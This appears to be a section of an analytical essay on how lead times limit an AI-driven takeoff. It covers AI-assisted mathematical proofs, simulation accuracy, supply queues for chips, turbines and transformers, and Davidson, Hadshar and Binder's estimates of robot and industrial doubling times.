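Mathematics shows how fast research can move without physical experiments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

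Mathematical proofs may also have to be worked out in order, because some results depend on others. But nothing has to grow or wear out between steps, so faster thinking and more computing power can shorten almost all of the work.

Checking is slower without a formal proof. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, many but not all with proofs in Lean. A day later, it withdrew three because of a sign error. Institutions can take even longer. After OpenAI published an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem appeared to be settled but that evaluating the work and assigning credit would take time.

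Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can do difficult reasoning, but weak evidence of how fast it could advance biology or materials science. AI research falls between mathematics and those sciences. Its experiments need chips and time, but they don't depend on how fast cells grow or machines wear.

### How far simulation can replace waiting

Simulation could bring other fields closer to mathematics. In Trammell's robot factory, an accurate enough simulator would let engineers test many changes at once before rebuilding anything.

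How much time a simulator saves depends on the kind of wait. Suppose the six months of waiting in the 24-month project are six one-month tests, each depending on the one before. If a simulator replaces all but the final test, the project takes about 1.2 months, and the speedup rises from 3.9 times to about 20 times. If the wait is a single six-month endurance test that the company must still do, the simulator doesn't shorten it.

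Accuracy matters more as the chain gets longer. Suppose a mistake in any simulated test makes the final test fail, and the team has to start again. If the simulator is right 90% of the time at each of the five steps, all five are right 59% of the time, and the project takes two months on average. If it is right only half the time at each step, the average is over three years, far longer than running every test for real. The simulator has to be right about 72% of the time at each step to save any time.

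Engineers can also speed up the physical process. For failures caused by heat-driven chemical reactions, they use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = e^[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the energy the reaction needs to start, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times faster at 125°C than at 55°C, so a six-week test is equivalent to almost nine years of use. If E is actually 0.5, the same test is equivalent to only about two and a half years. The test is also misleading if the heat causes failures that would not occur in normal use.

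Simulations are easiest to trust where people regularly compare them with reality. Weather forecasters find out within days how accurate they were. In the CASP contest, organisers ask for predictions of protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of them about as accurately as an experiment. However, a protein's shape isn't enough to predict everything it does in a living body.

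AI could build simulators faster and choose more informative experiments to test them. But a simulator that is accurate for existing designs may fail for a very different one, and a takeoff would produce many such designs. If the simulated process takes years, collecting the data to correct the simulator would also take years, unless a faster test had already proved reliable.

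## Chips, electricity and construction

A software explosion could run on chips that companies already own, but the other two loops depend on manufacturing and construction. More computing power requires data centres, power stations and eventually more chip factories, and the time needed to build them determines how long each cycle takes.

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a data centre with about a million AI chips, which would draw over a gigawatt (GW), as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. It can place most of its orders on the same day, so the waits overlap and the data centre opens when the last essential item arrives. Paying to speed up any other item would not make it open sooner.

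### From order to operation

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the wait for tens of thousands of accelerators, the processors that do most AI computing, at about half a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, produced only 1 million to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators in 2024, so an order for a million would have taken at least half of that year's H100 output. A company that pays more can move up the queue, but another buyer then waits longer.

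Increasing the total supply of AI chips would require more memory, packaging and factory capacity. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, and by October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading supplier, had sold everything it could make in 2026. A new memory factory takes two to three years to build. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, is easier to expand, and TSMC set out to double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025.

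Making processors requires lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes most of these machines and delivers them 12 to 18 months after an order. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing factory takes two years, including delivery, installation and the time to get production running well. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including about three for construction.

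Building a data centre usually takes one to three years, though Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, will probably take four or five. Getting the electrical equipment can take longer than constructing the building. A data centre needs large transformers to convert the high voltage of power lines into one it can use. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey that found an average wait of 128 weeks for these, and 144 weeks for the largest units, which connect power plants to the grid. Transformers ordered today would arrive around May 2029, and the largest units around September 2029.

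New gas turbines would take longest. The US average is about six years, so they would arrive at the end of 2032, several years after the building was ready. A grid connection would avoid that wait, but the company would need approval for it.

The project also needs engineers and electricians. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, notes that gas-fired power projects for data centres recruit from the same pool of workers as oil and gas companies. Higher wages can staff one site within weeks by drawing workers from another, but training new electricians takes an apprenticeship of about four years.

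| Input | Lead time | Effect of more money |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 6 months for tens of thousands | A better place in the queue |
| High-bandwidth memory | About a year; 2–3 years from a new factory | Reserves future output |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 years for new lines | More capacity fairly soon |
| Lithography machines | 12–18 months | Reserves a delivery |
| Chip factories | 2 years to upgrade, 4–5 to build | More factories, but hardly any sooner |
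| Large gas turbines | 3–6 years | Reserves a delivery, or buys a used turbine sooner |
| Large transformers | About 2½ years | Reserves a delivery |
| Skilled trades | Weeks to hire, years to train | Moves workers from other projects |

Over one year, the industry as a whole can increase its supply of most of these inputs only slowly, even though a single rich buyer can get more of nearly all of them.

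### A year for every factor of ten

Lead times also grow with the size of the order, because larger orders run into new constraints. Epoch AI estimated how long a company would have to wait at each level of investment in computing power.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
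| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase.

Epoch AI's forecast starts from OpenAI's computing power, which was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, lowering average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

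Most of this five-year delay depends on how investors behave. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 factors of ten, so the lead time for the final order would be only 1.8 years longer than it is now. The cluster would arrive around 2032 if companies kept placing orders on the old schedule, and could arrive on time if they ordered earlier to allow for the wait. The delay reaches five years only if it accumulates from one step to the next, which happens if investors wait to see what each expansion earns before committing to a larger one.

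Such caution is reasonable when an overestimate could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. But investors may not need to wait for the full results if benchmarks become better predictors of a model's earnings. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the funding. Epoch AI considers it plausible that lead times grow only half as fast as it assumed. It also expects that developers could keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

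The table's estimate for power plant construction now looks too optimistic. The largest US plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI used the low end of that range because it expected demand from AI to overcome some of the usual obstacles. So far, that demand has instead lengthened the queue for turbines.

### Growth through 2026

The slowdown had not clearly appeared by 2026. OpenAI reported that its computing capacity more than tripled, from 0.6 GW in 2024 to about 1.9 GW in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together raised their capital spending about 1.7-fold, from about $175 billion in 2024 to about $295 billion in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to raise it by a similar proportion, to about $500 billion that year. Orders for electrical equipment have accelerated. GE Vernova (2026), one of the largest makers of power equipment, received over $5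 billion of data-centre orders in the first half of 2026, more than double its total for 2025.

However, these figures are a weak test of the forecast. At 2.2-fold growth a year, computing power increases tenfold in about three years, so lead times would lengthen by only about four months each year. A year's worth of growth would take 16 months, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Much of the equipment that started running in 2026 was ordered before the longest queues formed. Spending can also rise faster than computing power if suppliers raise their prices.

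OpenAI's growth is evidence against the claim that physical lead times already prevent computing power from growing quickly. OpenAI tripled its capacity in a year when transformers took more than two years to arrive, because it and its suppliers could use equipment ordered earlier.

### Turbines and transformers

A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, global orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while the world's factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year. The consultancy expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price.

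At full capacity, the factories could make 110 GW in less than two years, so this gap alone doesn't explain a six-year wait. But new orders keep arriving. A Mitsubishi Power executive puts annual demand above 100 GW, three times the pre-pandemic level, and delivery times at five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Waits also vary by manufacturer. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports three years or more at Siemens Energy.

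GE Vernova's planned expansion would shorten the wait for its turbines by about a year. In mid-2026, the company had 116 GW of turbines under contract, including reservations, and was about to reach an output of 20 GW a year. At that rate, the last customer would wait almost six years. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the wait falls to a little over four and a half years. The planned growth in output is about 11% a year, far below the growth of spending on AI.

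Mitsubishi Heavy Industries also plans to double its turbine capacity through 2028, and Siemens Energy runs important factories around the clock. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes an Italian manufacturer's return to the United States to meet the demand. But all of them need blades that can survive the hottest part of the turbine, and a company that doubles its assembly lines still has to wait for those blades. Each blade is grown as a single crystal of metal, which Wood Mackenzie calls the industry's critical bottleneck because only a handful of suppliers can do it at scale.

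Electrical transformers are also hard to get quickly. They need a special electrical steel that only a few mills make, custom engineering and months of testing. Data centres compete for them with utilities replacing old equipment and with factories switching to electricity. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50%, but only by 2030.

Data centres can still grow much faster than these factories if their developers outbid other buyers for equipment. Bloomberg Government's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reports a forecast that US spending on power-generation equipment for data centres could rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion in 2030. This 25-fold increase is possible partly because data centres started with a small share of the market, and developers will have few other buyers left to outbid once they are the largest customers.

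### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Turbine makers could afford to expand faster. Wood Mackenzie reports that GE Vernova is spending over $160 million to raise its output of large turbines from about 50 a year to between 70 and 80. In the first half of 2026, the company returned $3.9 billion to its shareholders, about 24 times what it is spending on the expansion.

Manufacturers are reluctant to expand partly because demand may not last. Utility Dive reports that turbine makers expanded during the dot-com boom and had too much capacity when it collapsed. If a new factory takes two years to build and five more to earn back its cost, demand has to stay high for seven years. If a supplier sees a 5% chance each year of the boom ending, the chance of it lasting seven years is about 70%. At 15% a year, it is about 32%. The manufacturer can avoid this risk by raising prices and letting customers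 wait.

The order books overstate how certain demand is, because many customers pay only to reserve a place in the production schedule, often before they know what they will build. According to Global Data Center Hub, 2 GW of the 21 GW of gas equipment agreements GE Vernova signed in the first quarter of 2026 were firm orders.

Recent news about turbine demand is mixed. In October, GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Two weeks later, Siemens Energy's executives said that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

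The shortage is therefore partly due to suppliers' lack of confidence in future demand, which buyers can ease by committing money. A buyer can pay for a factory in advance, sign a contract for ten years of output, or order equipment before finding a use for it. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed an agreement to supply power to a Microsoft data centre in Texas. The plant should start producing power in 2028, about four years after the turbine order but only about two years after Microsoft's agreement.

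Rapid progress in AI might convince suppliers within months that demand will last. But they would only start expanding then, and the blade makers and steel mills would have to be convinced too.

### Ways around the queue

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built for over 100,000 accelerators. It took 122 days, about a sixth of the two years that Epoch AI considers typical for that size. xAI moved into an empty factory instead of putting up a new building, and supplemented the grid with mobile gas turbines. Colossus is good evidence that money and determination can shorten construction, but much weaker evidence that they can speed up manufacturing, because xAI used chips and turbines that other companies could already make.

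Builders have since copied parts of this approach. Vaughan's *5 Ingenious Hacks That Are Boosting AI Data Centers* mentions tents, jet engines and abandoned industrial sites. The jet engines are often aeroderivative turbines, which use the core of an aircraft engine to drive a generator. *Air power* (2026), a note from the US Energy Information Administration, reports that Texas data centres have already installed converted engines of 48 megawatts (MW) each. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) describes a larger order by the data-centre company Crusoe for 13 such generators with a combined output of 650 MW. The supplier announced the order in April 2026 and plans to deliver by summer 2027.

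Used turbines can also save years. Two used 14.5 MW turbines sold for $12.5 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. But the number of old machines is limited, and asking prices are rising. 凤凰网's *AI太缺电，意外带火了一门旧生意* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, describes one project that uses more than 100 small turbines of different makes on a single site. By late 2025, waits for mobile turbines already stretched into the 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*.

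Small generators are easier to make in large numbers. TechSpot reports that Cummins nearly doubled its output of diesel generators in a year. But small generators waste more fuel, and data centres mostly use diesel ones for backup.

An AI company can afford to shorten its wait for electricity by using an on-site gas plant, as long as generators are available to buy. MEXC reports that BNP Paribas analysts put electricity from such a plant for Meta in Ohio at $175 per megawatt-hour, about twice what industrial customers normally pay. For a data centre using a full gigawatt, the difference comes to about $770 million a year. Leaving the data centre's chips idle for a year would waste more, $2 billion to $6 billion, if they cost $10 billion to $30 billion and stay useful for five years.

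Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, don't need turbine blades. Manufacturers build them as small standard units and can install them within months, but the industry's output is still tiny compared with that of turbine makers.

Factories can also produce solar panels and batteries in large quantities, but the size of the installation is a difficulty. To supply 1 gigawatt day and night in a sunny place, a company needs about 4 gigawatts of panels, 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries and 80 square kilometres of land. It would still need another power source for long cloudy periods. A smaller solar installation could save fuel and reduce the number of generators needed, but it would not replace them all.

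Flexible demand makes better use of existing power plants. The grid has spare capacity except at a few peak times, when a data centre could pause some of its work or switch to batteries. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new large users if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. That estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, and the new users would still need transformers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are adopting flexibility and alternative technologies that they once considered too unwieldy.

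### What AI could speed up

People found nearly all of these workarounds without much help from AI. The workarounds show that builders can shorten some lead times, but not how much further an advanced AI could shorten them. Epoch AI mentions robots on construction sites and AI that optimises project designs, and calls both very speculative.

Scheduling is probably the easiest part of construction for AI to improve. Patel (2026), in *Is the Power Project Crunch Upending the Owner—EPC Model?*, describes developers who bring in contractors earlier and follow their supply chains more closely. AI could track thousands of parts at once, look for used equipment and change the order of work when a delivery is late. But a project still can't be finished until its last essential part arrives.

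AI could also do much of the custom engineering for transformers. This would save little time at first, because most of the 128-week lead time is spent waiting for a factory slot. A standard design that factories can build and test faster would help more, since it would increase the whole industry's output. For turbines, AI might find a design that works with ordinary blades but is less efficient. A manufacturer would still have to test the new turbine and set up production, and nobody has shown how much time the design would save after those steps.

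Substitution has the best evidence behind it, because better software already reduces the electricity and chips needed for a given amount of AI work. If software efficiency triples in a year, as it has recently, the same gigawatt can do three times as much useful work. Better chip designs can also raise the output of existing factories. Companies have so far used these gains to do more AI work, so the gains have not shortened the queue for power.

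How much these constraints matter depends on the period an argument covers. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years, which leaves time for only one generation of new leading-edge chip factories, or about three rounds of upgrades to existing ones. With a five-year construction delay across the economy, actual growth of 30% a year would require an economy that could grow 134% a year without the delay. If AI halved the delay, the required rate would fall to 64%.

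## Robots that build robots

Builders, turbine makers and mining companies all need workers. In an industrial explosion, factories would build robots to do this work. Physical production, which now takes decades to double, might then double every year or so.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It advises each worker in real time, improves the factory's processes and coordinates large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early.

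In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as a network of factories can make every part of every machine in it. In the third stage, very small machines do the building, because small things are quicker to make. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar consider doubling times of days or weeks possible. Nobody has built such machines, and arguments about the next ten years depend mostly on the first two stages.

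For the first stage, they estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |
| All three | 12, rounded to 10 | |

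The factor of three looks too high. The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that a US plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, information technology and education explain only about a third of the differences between plants. The rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. If AI closed that third of the gap, output would rise by about 12%.

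Doubling the number of manual workers also wouldn't double output unless they had twice as many machines. With the same machines and a labour share of 0.6, output would rise about 1.5-fold. These two changes reduce the total from 12 to about 3.4. That would still equal more than four years of growth at 30% a year, but it could happen only once. The estimate also relies on comparisons between existing workers and plants, because nobody has measured how constant AI direction affects a whole factory.

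### The first doubling

The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long it would take if robots could do all physical work and AI controlled them. The first compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take 2.1 years to produce value equal to its capital. (The original calculation inverts the fraction and has billions instead of trillions, but its answer of two years is right.) With continuous reinvestment, the capital would double in 1.4 years, or in 1.8 years if a tenth of it had to be replaced each year.

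Davidson and Hadshar shorten the first doubling from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by assuming that AI management makes the capital two to four times as productive. This is their weakest assumption. If the productivity gain were between 12% and 50%, as the differences between plants suggest, the first doubling would take 1.4 to 1.9 years.

The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But building more robots eventually requires more factories, which usually take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would do the design and management work that now makes up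 part of a robot's cost.

They trust this method less, with good reason. Binder gets a payback time of six weeks by assuming a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour. Nobody yet sells a robot that can do everything a worker does, either for $30,000 or for $30 an hour. The method also assumes that manual work stays as valuable as it is today, however many robots there are. If robots halved the price of that work, the payback time would double.

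Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Their evidence fits a first doubling of about two years better than one of about a year.

Later doublings should be faster because manufacturers learn as they produce more. In most comparable industries, production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and in the economy as a whole it has to double about three times. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings. If the first robot doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the fourth takes one year and starts almost five years after the first began. Learning would therefore matter much more to an argument about ten years of growth than to one about five.

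### How fast an economy can copy itself

A robot factory also needs mines, power stations and builders, which the comparison of factories with their output leaves out. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes them by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Other tables record each industry's machines and buildings. Binder combines them with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann developed for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything:

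x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs for each unit of output. The growth rate g is the same for every industry, and only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible g.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, machines work in either factories or steel mills. Each factory machine builds one new machine a year from 5 tonnes of steel, and each mill machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. The economy grows fastest with two factory machines for every mill machine, because the mills then make exactly as much steel as the factories use. Every three machines build two more each year, so their number grows 67% a year. If one machine in fifteen wears out each year, growth falls to 60%, and the economy doubles in about 14 months. If poorer ore halved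 the mills' output, the economy would need equal numbers of machines in mills and factories, and doubling would take 19 months.

The real calculation gives similar results. The table adds one complication at a time.

| The calculation includes | Doubling time at present working hours | With plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
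| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The conclusion holds up well. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for the US and 17 other rich countries, using a coarser version of the tables. If we leave out two countries with unreliable data, the doubling times all fall between 1.0 and 1.8 years. Longer delays have a fairly small effect. If buildings take an average of two years to become useful and equipment takes six months, the economy doubles in 1.5 years. A five-year delay on all capital would lengthen the doubling time to about 2.9 years, slightly too slow to meet the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. Consumption has a larger effect, and in the last row growth at present working hours also falls just short of that threshold.

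In Binder's original calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder understates this effect in a later summary, writing that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

The calculation starts from an economy in which machines already do all the work. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder takes a similar position, that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. The tables can't show whether full automation will happen, but they make it hard to argue that slow reproduction of factories would prevent explosive growth if it does.

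### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. In the mix that would grow fastest, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and primary metals' share is 11 times what it is now.

Suppose the two-industry economy has 100 machines. Ten make steel and machines, and the other 90 make consumer goods and can't switch. At 60% a year, the 10 grow to 110 in four years, which doubles the total to 200. The next doubling takes only 1.7 years, because most machines now contribute to growth.

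Binder's 71-industry model of the US economy follows a similar path. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It is the slowest essential industry to grow because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Machinery and metals start small and double within months.

The recorded equipment shortages match the order in which industries grow in the model, but not the speed. Power shortages are delaying data centres. Yet GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by only about 11% a year, while machinery in the model grows many times faster. This doesn't refute the model, because the model assumes unlimited robot labour and investors who are sure of future demand.

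However, equipment makers would have to expand several times over before US electricity generation could double in four years. US power stations generate about 500 GW on average. Adding another 500 GW with gas turbines would take all the world's turbine factories more than seven years at their present output. Supplying the same power with solar panels would require about 8,000 GWh of batteries, or four years of world production.

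Binder leaves the queues for turbines and transformers out of the construction delays. A transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait 128 weeks because of the queue. Binder argues that such queues reflect a shortage of capacity, which is right for an economy that has already rebalanced. During the transition, the model limits each industry to the capacity it has. But with only 71 industries, it treats turbine blades and electrical steel, which only a few companies can make, as ordinary machinery and metal. The four-year figure is therefore closer to the shortest plausible time than to a central forecast, even with full automation.

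### How many robots factories could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, starts from existing factories and suppliers instead. It assumes that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and leaves out robots that help build robots.

By one estimate, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling production every six months. The older robotic arm industry made about 570,000 arms a year, and its production took eight years to double.

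Counts for 2026 suggest that humanoid production has kept up this pace. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier. The earlier trend would have given about 21,000. Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide figures of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports an even higher figure for China from another industry group. All these numbers are small, and Denain and Rivière note that most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do useful work.

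The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. If humanoid production keeps doubling every six months, it will reach this limit around the end of 2027.

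Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need neither clean rooms nor nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect supply to quadruple by 2030 and think a surge in demand could increase it 10 to 30 times. By their account, the supply of reducers limits robot production for a year or two and then grows with investment.

With unlimited funding, new robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Staffing would be manageable, since the factories would need about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

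### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière look mostly at wars to see how quickly factories respond when demand suddenly jumps. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
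| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 times, which leaves out the rubber and drone cases. Synthetic rubber had the fastest growth in the table, but the United States took four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency. Tank and plane manufacturers could use existing car factories. Humanoids fall between these cases, because car plants can assemble them but the supply of reducers has to grow many times over.

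If useful robots cause a similar surge in demand at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year, the wartime range implies production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this estimate to allow for factories and reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

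If production rises steadily to 10 million a year, manufacturers will have made about 7 million robots by then, or about 2 million if it rises to 1.5 million a year. Binder's forecast of tens of millions within a few years of full automation therefore matches only the upper end. But a robot that works around the clock covers about four workers' hours, so even 7 million robots could do the work of 28 million people, more than twice the US manufacturing workforce. For an industrial explosion that starts in one country, the robots' abilities are a bigger uncertainty than the number that factories can make.

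Other forecasts vary much more. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that converting car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though it could take much longer. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million to a billion robots. A billion within five years looks very optimistic given Denain and Rivière's figures. They find that a humanoid factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every car factory would yield about 80 million humanoids a year.

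### Minerals, energy and heat

Most metals are abundant enough for several doublings of the economy. Copper is the most limiting of the metals that industry uses in bulk. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so companies have to process more rock to get each tonne. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. Because mining is a small part of the economy, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 2 percentage points over the first several doublings. Aluminium could also replace copper in many cables and motors.

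Opening mines fast enough is harder. According to the International Energy Agency, a new mine takes more than 16 years on average from discovery to production. Exploration and feasibility studies take about 12 of those years, and construction takes two to three. A company with a fully explored deposit could therefore produce metal within a five-year takeoff, but one that still has to find a deposit would probably need more than ten years. Binder's calculation includes the extra capital that poorer ores require, but not the time needed to find and assess them. Existing mines would have to supply most of the metal for the first doubling.

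Oil would run short first. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and growing to five times today's size would take more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

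An energy shortage would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the economy could switch from fossil fuels to electricity. If plants ran day and night and construction had no delays, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 years with fossil fuels to about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, at the costs forecast for 2030.

Heat is a firmer limit, because all the energy people use ends up warming the planet. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled six times and came from nuclear or fossil sources, it would add about 1% to the absorbed heat and warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, not counting any greenhouse effect. Ten doublings would warm it by about 11°C. Solar panels add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

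If electricity took four years to double, then two, and then about a year each time, six doublings would take roughly ten years. The limit set by heat is therefore too far off to prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but it could constrain one within a few years after that.

### Where AI could speed up production

Simpler robots are probably the quickest way around the shortage of reducers. Halving the number of planetary and cycloidal reducers in each humanoid would double the limit to a million robots a year. Denain and Rivière report that better software has often made up for simple hardware, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with basic grippers. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. These are good reasons to think many jobs don't need a humanlike hand, but they don't show that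 simple robots could do every job in a factory's supply chain. Some manufacturers are also making their robots more complex. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if others copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

Tesla also provides the best test of converting a car plant. 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the last Model S and Model X cars left the line in Fremont, California, in early May, and that workers needed about four months to replace it with a line for the Optimus robot. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that production had begun by late October and that Elon Musk said customers might get their first robots in 2027. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, so converting a plant can save a Western company more than a year over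 building a new one.

But a newly installed line may not be able to make many robots. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk expects output to rise slowly at first. Tesla's eventual target for Fremont is a million robots a year, twice what the world's reducer factories could now support. People also carried out the Fremont conversion, so it doesn't show how much faster AI would make the next one. 80,000 Hours guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than past efforts, but no experiment supports that range.

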